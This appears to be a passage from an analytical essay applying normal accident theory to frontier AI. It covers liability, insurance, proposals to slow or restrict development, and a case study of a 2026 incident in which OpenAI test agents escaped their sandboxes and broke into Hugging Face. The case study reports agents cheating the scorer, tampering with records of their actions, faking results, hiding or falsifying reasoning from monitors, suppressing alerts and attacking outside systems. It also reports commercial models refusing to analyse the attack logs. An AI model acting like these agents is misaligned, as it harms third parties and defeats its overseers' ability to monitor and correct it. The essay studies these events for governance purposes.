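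Insurance can make a company less careful, since the insurer will pay for accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines when insurers more than make up for this through inspections, safety research and conditions on the policy. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concludes that insurers can do the most good with catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers punish a company whose product hurts them, but have less reason to do so when it hurts strangers.

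Insurers are moving away from covering AI. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* says OpenAI had reportedly found only about $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although people familiar with the matter disagreed about the figure. That would pay for 0.3% of a $100 billion disaster. OpenAI and Anthropic both considered setting aside investors' money instead.

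Insurance for large AI losses is hard to buy, partly because insurers lack reliable data on them. A law requiring full cover would therefore stop any developer from deploying a system if it could neither buy that cover nor raise the money to insure itself. Weil accepts that result, arguing that a company should not deploy a system if it cannot persuade an insurer or its own investors to cover the risk.

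### What the nuclear industry did

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s, when no insurer would cover the worst accident a reactor could have. The US Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the industry's liability. Today the owner of each plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the bill, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. In the countries that follow the Paris Convention, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), at least €700 million comes from private insurance, €500 million from the country itself and €300 million from a group of countries.

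Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends a similar system for accidents in which a frontier model causes, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Liability would be strict, capped by law and limited to the developer, which would have to carry insurance. American nuclear insurers pool their money in one organisation, so they do not compete by lowering prices or overlooking risks, and they send engineers to inspect the plants. The industry also has its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. No such body existed when engineers warned about the stuck valve before the Three Mile Island accident. When one power company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and two top executives lost their jobs.

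Weil rejects the cap, arguing that it suits a law meant mainly to compensate victims but leaves the public bearing the risk of any larger disaster. Weil adds that regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to do this for frontier models. Trout answers that a company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a high cap backed by insurance makes it pay more than it would with no cap. Trout also argues that a cap far above $200 billion would not make developers more careful and would only reduce their activity, which Trout counts as a disadvantage. If Perrow's argument holds for frontier models, reducing activity is the goal, because care cannot remove the remaining risk.

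Making only the developer liable also has a drawback. The Paris Convention makes the company that runs the reactor liable, while Trout would make the company that builds the model liable. A customer who connects the model to a payment system without a pause or check may have created the tight coupling, but Trout's rule would give that customer no legal reason to add slack.

AI companies could also jointly pay for damages that exceed the assets of the company responsible, as the reactor owners do. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, calls this "shared residual liability". Ten developers with $10 billion each could together pay for a $100 billion accident at one of them, and each would have a reason to watch the others. But if a shared flaw caused accidents of that size at all ten in the same week, their combined assets would not cover the damage.

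For risks that no insurer could cover, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that developers pay the government a fee before each large training run. The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that are more common than the group predicted, which gives people a reason to answer honestly if they expect most others to. To discourage developers from understating the danger, the government could leave out each developer's own answers when calculating its fee.

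Trout gives the fee that the US government charged nuclear plants as an example of a poor one. It depended only on power output, so it gave operators no reason to run the plants more safely. In the earlier example, a correct fee would be $90 million, and the company would owe it even if near misses were too rare for Weil's method to work. The government would still have to rely on the same uncertain estimates, and although a fee deters companies from risking extinction, it cannot compensate anyone if extinction happens.

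### The moral crumple zone

When a court cannot easily find fault with a machine, it may blame the person nearest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the company that designed it. Elish's cases include Three Mile Island.

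Htin applies the idea to the Uber crash of 2018. The safety driver was streaming a television show when the car hit a pedestrian, and prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. Uber, whose engineers had turned off the emergency brake, reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Htin argues that the driver's inattention was predictable, because people asked to watch a machine that nearly always works soon stop watching. In a 2016 experiment with a simulated fire, every participant followed a robot towards a blocked exit, although the robot had already malfunctioned and a marked exit was available.

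Maas warned in 2018 that AI accidents could create moral crumple zones, in which people take the blame for failures they had little control over. The risk grows when a law requires human oversight of a system that no human can oversee. Htin gives the example of a doctor who must check an AI system that detects tumours from patterns too subtle for people to see. The doctor could be blamed for ignoring the evidence if they overrule the system and the patient dies, or for failing to check the result if they accept a wrong one.

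Htin would presume that the developer was negligent whenever an AI system causes unexplained harm, unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised safety standard. Companies that deploy AI would have to give human operators a job that a person can do, for example by having a judge write down the reasons for a sentence before seeing the system's risk score. These rules would take blame off the operator, but nobody would be liable for a normal accident if the developer could show that it had followed the standard.

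### The law in late 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and a victim has to prove a defect but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the harm, the court must presume either one once the victim has shown that it is likely. Only individuals can claim, so a company could not claim for damage an AI agent did to its systems.

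The directive covers only defective products, and some normal accidents may involve none, since products that are each safe enough alone can do harm together. Developers can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence. A proposed second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

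The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI, and senators introduced bills with opposite aims in 2025. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue over AI systems as defective products. The RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI tools used by professionals such as doctors, if the developers publish enough information about the tools. Texas already protects developers who follow a recognised risk management framework, according to Htin. State governments are also suing under older laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for negligence and strict liability, among other claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

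California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, a harm to rights that the whole community shares. It does not include a negligence claim. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and it wants court orders requiring the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

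The state also asks for $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each loss of control counted as one violation, the penalties would total about $400,000. Courts can instead count the people a company misled, which could make the total far larger. Even so, the court orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties. No court has ruled on the allegations.

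### Pleading that the accident was inevitable

A developer could use normal accident theory as a defence against a negligence claim. The victim has to show that the harm was foreseeable and that some reasonable precaution would have prevented it. The developer could answer that this was a normal accident, which neither foresight nor care would have prevented.

Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not its exact sequence, so a company that has warned for years that AI agents could break into other people's systems will struggle to call such a break-in a surprise. California uses OpenAI's warnings in this way, noting that the company has talked about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". Htin expects incident databases to have the same effect, because developers could no longer claim ignorance of a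 failure recorded there many times.

A company has a stronger argument when it claims that no precaution would have helped. Weil says that under current law, deciding not to build the system does not count as a reasonable precaution, so a victim has to name another one. Good candidates are measures that add slack or resilience, such as narrower permissions or a prepared way to stop the agent. A company that could not have prevented the first error might still be negligent for letting it spread.

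OpenAI offered a mild version of this defence when California sued it. A spokesperson said that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Following the industry's usual practice is not a complete defence in American law. In 1932 Judge Hand found tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although most tugs then had none either.

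A California law that took effect in January 2026 prevents companies from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, a developer that argues an accident was inevitable could weaken its own defense, because proving that no amount of care would have prevented the accident helps the victim show that the activity is abnormally dangerous.

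### Honest reports as evidence

Lawsuits give companies a reason to keep quiet about failures that others need to learn from. California's attorney general cites OpenAI's report that its agents had suppressed alerts from the systems monitoring them. A rival company reading this may decide to write fewer reports, or to have lawyers edit them first. Companies may also hesitate to warn about future accidents, since predicting a danger makes it easier to prove that the danger was foreseeable.

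But the state is also suing over what OpenAI left out. The company had publicly disclosed 27 incidents, according to Xinhua, but admitted more than 80 to investigators. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) describes the allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the court accepts this, other companies will see that partial disclosure is risky. Some may decide that full disclosure is safer, while others may disclose nothing.

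American aviation has a rule that partly reconciles lawsuits with frank accident investigation. Victims of a crash can sue the airline, but they cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence in a suit for damages and have to prove the facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI would need an independent body to write the reports. It would also need limits, because a company could try to keep embarrassing facts out of court by putting them in a report.

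Strict liability would ease the conflict between liability and candid incident reporting in ordinary cases, because a victim who does not have to prove carelessness has less use for a company's account of its mistakes. Weil's punitive damages would worsen the conflict, because a jury would want to know about every earlier sign of danger, and even reports of harmless events would become valuable evidence. A legislature that adopted Weil's proposal would therefore need to require reporting and employ inspectors, since few companies would voluntarily report an incident that could cost them $1.8 billion.

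## Restricting or giving up a technology

Under strict liability, each company decides whether a system earns enough to justify its risks. Perrow wanted society to make that decision openly, and his first recommendation in the closing chapter of *Normal Accidents* is to give up two technologies. Most writers who apply his theory to AI accept his explanation of accidents but leave out this recommendation.

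### Perrow's three verdicts

Perrow judged technologies on two scales, catastrophic potential and the cost of the alternatives. Catastrophic potential is the ability to kill hundreds of people "in one blow" or to shorten or cripple other lives. A *Book Review* for a class at Ohio University explains that he counted the risks to bystanders and future generations as well as to operators and passengers. The cost of the alternatives is what society would lose by getting the same benefits another way or going without them.

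| Verdict | Perrow's examples | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Abandon** | Nuclear weapons, nuclear power | The unavoidable risks outweigh any reasonable benefit |
| **Restrict** | Some shipping, genetic engineering | Society needs the technology or gains a lot from it, but runs more risk than it has to |
| **Tolerate and improve** | Chemical plants, air travel, mining, fossil-fuel power stations, cars | The industry partly corrects itself, and modest efforts would make it safer |

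Perrow's chart of complexity and coupling puts chemical plants and aircraft in the same cell as nuclear plants, so he expected normal accidents in all three. But he thought society could live with the accidents in chemical plants and aircraft, so a technology's place on the chart doesn't by itself determine whether to restrict it or give it up.

Critics can fairly object that both scales depend on Perrow's own judgement, and that the ranking gives rare disasters more weight than steady harm. Coal smoke kills people every year without an accident, and carbon dioxide from coal harms the future generations whom Perrow wanted to count. A country that closes its reactors may burn more coal instead. The Bhopal leak in December 1984, the year the book came out, also undermined his verdict on chemical plants. Perrow blamed the leak on avoidable mistakes, but people living near a plant need protection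 from its failures whatever the cause.

Perrow argued in defence that people reasonably dread a disaster that destroys a whole community more than the same number of scattered deaths. That is a good reason to give disasters extra weight, but it doesn't establish how much, and the verdict on nuclear power depends on the amount.

### Making the targets smaller

In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow assumed that organisations would keep failing, whether the cause was a storm, an accident or an attack. He therefore advised governments to break up concentrations of hazard, so that any one failure does less damage. He wanted fewer people living on flood plains, less poisonous material stored near cities, and no single firm dominating a vital service. He objected to Microsoft's dominance, for example, because its software ran on so many computers that one flaw could affect most of them.

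Suppose a company keeps 1,000 tonnes of chlorine at one site, with a 1% chance each year of losing it all. If it moves the chlorine to ten sites with 100 tonnes each and the same 1% chance at each, the average loss stays at 10 tonnes a year. The chance of at least one leak rises to nearly 10%, but a leak of 1,000 tonnes becomes almost impossible. Following Perrow's advice therefore means more accidents, but smaller ones. This is worthwhile when harm grows faster than the size of the leak, for example because a large leak fills every hospital in the city.

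The same reasoning favours variety among the AI models that hospitals, banks and power companies rely on. It doesn't apply to the most capable models, because each copy of a model can do everything the original can, so nobody can divide its abilities the way a company divides its chlorine. If one escaped model could do irreparable harm, that harm could start in more places when ten companies have such models than when one does.

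### Applying the two scales to frontier models

The loss from giving up a technology depends on the alternative. The alternative to training a more capable model is to keep using existing models, so the loss is only what the new model would have added.

Frontier models would belong with the technologies to abandon if one failure could do harm that nobody could recover from, safety work barely reduced that risk, and existing models or specialised tools could supply most of the benefits. They would belong in the restricted group if the harm could be severe, expensive safeguards demonstrably reduced it, and the new models did valuable things that older ones could not. They would belong in the same group as air travel if there were evidence that failures stay small and that developers fix the cause each time.

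The evidence on catastrophic potential consists mostly of forecasts. According to the complaint in a November lawsuit against AI companies, Anthropic told investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. A company's warning about its own product carries some weight, but companies also list dangers for investors to protect themselves from lawsuits. On the other scale, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which people had failed to prove for more than 150 years. New models can therefore add something that existing ones lack.

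Bianchi and colleagues mention only two of Perrow's groups, the technologies to abandon and those to redesign. They write that "abandoning AI is not an option" because hopes for a better future usually invoke improved AI. This reason concerns only the cost of the alternatives, and it is weak evidence that the cost is high. Many people in the 1950s hoped for almost free electricity from reactors, but Perrow still recommended giving reactors up. Hopes for improved AI also don't show how much people would lose if developers stopped at a particular level of capability.

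Bianchi and colleagues also claim that nobody can stop AI development because it is too entangled with future economic developments. This does not show that stopping would be unwise, and a society can still influence an entanglement that lies in the future. Their conclusion against abandoning AI was easier to defend in January 2023 than their reasons for it. They judged that the AI of the time was unlikely to cause severe destruction, and Perrow's scheme would not have recommended abandoning a technology with so little catastrophic potential. But they left out restriction, which Perrow recommended for technologies that are both valuable and dangerous.

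### The precautionary principle

Maas suggested that the precautionary principle could justify measures such as looser coupling, limits on a system's speed or autonomy outside its intended setting, and a variety of designs, but did not propose giving up AI. AEI describes the principle as justifying strict regulation of a new technology's release when scientists are uncertain about its effects, especially if the damage could be serious or irreversible.

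The principle fits awkwardly with the rest of Maas's argument. Under it, governments should act even when they don't know whether harm will follow, whereas Maas argues that large errors are inevitable. Someone who is sure of that needs no special rule for uncertainty and can compare the expected harm with the benefits. Maas calls the risks "uncertain-yet-likely", which makes sense if accidents are bound to happen but nobody knows when, or how bad they will be. The principle then applies to uncertainty about the size of the accidents. It still doesn't specify which precaution a regulator should take, or how much evidence of danger is enough.

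AEI objects that rules derived from the principle are a poor fit for general-purpose models, and argues that governments should regulate particular applications case by case. This would work for a chatbot that gives medical advice, but it would not cover a model that breaks out of its developer's computers during a test, before anyone has chosen an application for it.

### Pacing the frontier

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, made the most prominent proposal of 2026 to restrict the technology in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He published it on 12 September, days after an Anthropic employee had quit over safety, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the leaders of other large AI companies had added their support.

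Amodei gives two reasons. AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face in July showed what a group of misaligned agents could do. He fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

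Pacing, as Amodei defines it, does not mean a halt to training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic has committed to this step whether or not its rivals follow.
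2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including ways to check compliance.

The argument for delaying a release is stronger if accidents are avoidable than if they are inevitable. Suppose that a new model has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident if its developer releases it today, and that research halves the removable part of the risk every six months. If all of the risk is removable, waiting a year reduces it to 0.5%. If 1.5 percentage points come from complexity that nobody can remove, waiting a year reduces it only to about 1.6%. *High reliability organizations* (2019) contrasts Leveson's confidence about such risks with Perrow's doubts, and Amodei's plan depends on Leveson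 being right.

Under an earlier scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, all participating developers would pause if tests showed that one developer's model had dangerous capabilities. It has four versions: developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, they agree among themselves to pause, they hire one auditor to test all their models, or the law requires the tests and the pause. Its proponents saw antitrust law as a major obstacle. That worry was justified, because a lawsuit now accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow down, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

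A government can restrict a technology by giving up one of its uses while tolerating or limiting others, an option that Perrow's ranking of whole technologies tends to obscure. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei also suggested banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons.

### The lawsuit seeking a halt

On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying more capable systems. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) adds that they also want to bar AI systems from conducting or directing research into such systems on their own. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the plaintiffs call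 unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

The plaintiffs in the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) call frontier systems "black boxes" and argue that the companies know of no reliable way to control them. The argument resembles Perrow's point about complexity, but it depends on what is known now. If a developer found a reliable method of control, the main reason for the freeze would disappear, whereas Perrow meant his case against reactors to hold even if safety methods improved.

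The plaintiffs discuss whether developing a technology is inevitable, rather than whether its accidents are. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, quotes their objection that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". Perrow believed that some accidents were inevitable but that the technologies causing them were not. Bianchi and colleagues treat both as unavoidable, so they can recommend only redesign and better regulation.

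OpenAI's pause in training gives some evidence that developers can stop. Bot Mutiny cites a Reuters report that the pause came after Florida asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and that OpenAI said it would not resume until it had more safeguards. One company's pause under legal pressure doesn't show whether the whole industry would stop, or for how long.

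### Keeping models inside the laboratory

Mills reported on 24 November, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some people inside and outside the companies propose reserving future frontier models for internal use, though outsiders could still benefit through products for fields such as science and mathematics. Others think companies should stop training new models.

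The staff who want to end training come closest to arguing from inevitability, but their reason differs from Perrow's. Trial-and-error training rewards models for high scores, and more capable models are better at cheating to get them. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for their monitors. One researcher expects that models smarter than people will be able to trick them. Perrow's normal accidents can happen in systems whose parts, such as valves and pumps, don't try to defeat their safeguards. Some of the insiders think the problem is fixable.

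Keeping a model internal would reduce misuse and the number of systems that depend on it. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The proposal would also concentrate the most capable systems in a few companies, out of the public's sight, which is the opposite of what Perrow advised in 2007. It would need something like Amodei's outside evaluators, because otherwise only a company's own staff could report a problem.

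### What a slowdown would cost

Supporters of rapid development reply that delay also kills people. Amodei, who thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) quotes Wilbur Wright's remark that anyone who wants perfect safety should sit on a fence and watch the birds. Wright's example supports risks that people take with their own lives, as a test pilot does, but a failed AI system may harm people who never agreed to the test.

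The losses from delay can be compared with the losses from an accident. Suppose that a new generation of models would save a million lives a year, and that a catastrophe would kill 100 million people. A year's delay would mean a million more deaths, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than one percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a reduction of about 1 in 8,000 is enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how bad the worst accident could be and how much a year of work would reduce the risk.

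### Rivals who do not stop

If companies in democratic countries slowed down, others might keep going, and nobody yet has a dependable way to make them stop. How much this matters depends on the danger. Stopping alone slightly reduces the risk of accidents. If ten developers each have a 1% yearly chance of a serious accident and one of them stops, the chance of at least one accident in a year falls from 9.6% to 8.6%. But stopping alone can make things worse when the danger is that a hostile government gains a decisive military advantage.

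Perrow wanted to abandon both nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but reactors are easier for one country to give up on its own. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 without waiting for France to do the same, because French reactors gave France no power over Germany. Very few governments have given up nuclear weapons, since rivals that kept theirs could threaten them. Frontier models resemble reactors when they draft contracts and weapons when they find flaws in an enemy's networks, and one model can do both.

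Amodei's proposal for coordination among democracies would leave out some of the countries that worry him most until its third step. The Toda Peace Institute argues in *The limits of a coalition of democracies* that such a coalition is too narrow for risks on the scale he describes. It recommends a United Nations process on verification that draws on the experience of arms control between distrustful rivals, and an international body with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

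### Learning only through use

Another reply is that developers can learn how to make powerful models safe only by building them. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed it, because models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn an almost endless amount from today's models, and expects that one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

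The comparison also weakens his own case. If researchers learned little about the models of 2026 from those of 2023, they may learn little about much more capable models from today's. A halt until developers could prove the next model safe might then never end, because some of the proof would have to come from studying that model. Developers could avoid this problem by increasing capability in small steps, with time to study each one. But that is a reasonable way to learn only if society could recover from a failure at the next step, and nobody can be sure of that before taking it.

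## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test case

Hugging Face could recover from the attack, which left an unusually detailed record. OpenAI published a technical report on it on 26 August 2026. The same day, three outside researchers who had spent six days at OpenAI's offices described the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The two accounts are detailed enough to compare the events with Perrow's definition of a normal accident.

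### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to capture a hidden code, called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but the sandboxes were connected to one internal service, a store of software packages that agents might need to install. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking because it wanted to see the most they could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale.

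Some of the test's 898 tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them despite repeated attempts. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another in July.

METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything, so they did not need to break into Hugging Face to get a passing score. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Although OpenAI's version had no such check, the agents spent days trying to fool the one they expected, and broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked.

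| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet, and created files on Hugging Face with access keys that its users had left exposed | Around this time an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and going online |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the software store | After an alarm, OpenAI's responders traced odd network activity to ExploitGym and a message board. They advised that the test need not stop |
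| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it crashed | OpenAI found the takeover, blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the store, which also erased their messages |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Found 14 Hugging Face access keys, got into its internal systems on 11 July and spread through them | Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out |
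| 13–19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research systems and took control of a cluster of servers | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. An alarm at OpenAI on 19 July started a new investigation |
| 20–29 July | Lost access as OpenAI shut the models down, the last copy on 29 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July and went public on 21 July |

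About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the July message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories, and took keys to its databases, internal messaging and cloud accounts. They also broke into software run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal and used it as a base. OpenAI says none of its customers' data was affected.

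Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company noticed the intrusion when an AI system that sorts security alerts linked several together. The first commercial models it asked to analyse its log of the attackers' actions refused, because their safety filters could not distinguish a company studying an attack from a criminal planning one. Hugging Face used an openly published model instead. The refusals are a small example of Perrow's point that a safety device can cause trouble in a situation its designers did not expect.

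### Limits of the investigation

The outside researchers saw about 1,300 records of agents at work, including the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards or its response were adequate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, though METR says any removals important to the conclusions are noted in the text.

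Because there was so much material, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. They found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. According to The Decoder, shortly before this investigation began, METR had urged companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

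The evidence is therefore much better on what the agents did than on what OpenAI's staff knew and why they made their decisions. Nearly all the public information about the staff's knowledge and reasons comes from OpenAI itself. This matters because the rival explanations of the incident differ mostly on those points.

### A normal accident to learn from

The most direct attempt to apply Perrow's theory is *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. It argues that complicated systems fail even when managed flawlessly, and that a society should welcome small failures because they reveal weaknesses before an enemy uses them.

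Its main evidence is the Morris worm. In November 1988 a student at Cornell University released a program meant to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread out of control, and it reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Administrators stopped it by improvising, which was easier because some of them knew each other's phone numbers. The first Computer Emergency Response Team was announced five weeks later and began with four part-time workers. Building a wider network of such teams took until about 2005. The commentary argues for building an equivalent for AI agents much faster, and against banning whole categories of experiment.

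The commentary uses Perrow loosely. It doesn't examine how complex or tightly coupled OpenAI's test was. It also says Perrow overlooked the possibility that a society might accept normal accidents because redesigning the technology would cost more, though that was roughly his verdict on chemical plants and air travel. The worm is an awkward precedent too, since a Cornell commission found that the student showed "reckless disregard" for the consequences, which suggests that more care would have prevented the accident.

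However, the proposed remedy does not depend on the label. Eight days passed between Hugging Face shutting out the agents and OpenAI's public admission, and for part of that time the two companies were investigating the same attack without knowing it. A response team that both companies trusted might have put the evidence together sooner.

### Neglect of basic precautions

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that security practitioners mostly blame the company for failing to take basic precautions. On this view, the remedy is ordinary security: separate systems, narrow permissions and strong passwords.

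Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own account. Many of its test sandboxes shared one password to the software store, and the store could reach the internet even though the sandboxes could not. OpenAI restarted the tests within two days of discovering that agents had taken control of the store. The company had a system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests.

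The best reply to the practitioners is that the agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, which no security team could have repaired. OpenAI blocked the flaw it had found, but agents reached the internet again by another route less than two days after it rebuilt the store. However, a team can protect against unknown flaws by cutting the connection between a dangerous test and anything that reaches the internet. OpenAI later removed the store from these sandboxes altogether, so this precaution was possible. The practitioners are right about this incident, even if ordinary security would not be enough against more capable agents.

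### A failure of alignment

Many AI safety researchers see the incident mainly as a failure of alignment, meaning that the models pursued aims their developers did not intend. The strongest evidence is that the agents knew the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined the attack soon after it began. METR searched the records and found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that did so.

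Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores because the results would help the others. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small faked results. As far as METR could tell, the agents meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people. A few agents refused to take part, and another, which had helped start the attack, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset.

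OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns behind this behaviour: cheating to get rewards, persisting with tasks that seem impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Some of the behaviour came from training, which rewarded agents when they got high scores by probing systems they were not supposed to touch. This probing became more common during one of the runs that produced the research model.

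On this view, the remedy is different training. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising that a task is broken and asking or stopping, and it is teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

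Alignment alone cannot explain the incident, because the same models behave very differently in different settings. OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. If the models had a fixed aim of breaking into other companies, this change should not have made so much difference. Better training would still help, because a model that breaks rules when it is stuck will eventually meet a setting that its developer forgot to protect.

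### Decisions that people made

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026), Nguyen, Meyer, Pickersgill and Kshirsagar argue that people at OpenAI set the goals and limits, so words like "rogue" hide managers' decisions behind a machine's behaviour. They count 64 days between 26 May, when an OpenAI team saw the first warning signs, and 29 July, when the company shut down the last copy of the model. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of safeguards for which a company can be held accountable.

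The choice of words affects what officials investigate. A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. Nguyen and colleagues argue that officials who start by asking why a model misbehaved help to build the company's defence, and that they should start instead with the people who designed the test, heard the alarms and chose to restart. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that hacking a website is a crime only if someone does it knowingly. An account in which no person intended anything may therefore greatly help a defendant.

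Their sequence of events is mostly accurate, but it makes the June warning look stronger than it was. They describe the 27 June alarm by saying that about 1,200 agents used the message board to send over 70,000 messages. Those are METR's figures for the board that agents created on 8 July, after OpenAI had erased the earlier one. The June warning was still serious, because responders understood that agents were using the store to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. But nobody has shown that responders saw activity on the later scale.

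Nguyen and colleagues also write that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. This is true of a test in a well-separated environment, but less clearly true of OpenAI's actual environment, where the agents got around the first repair. The argument for holding managers responsible doesn't need such a strong claim, because a company that cannot control its agents could still have chosen not to run them.

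### Organisational drift

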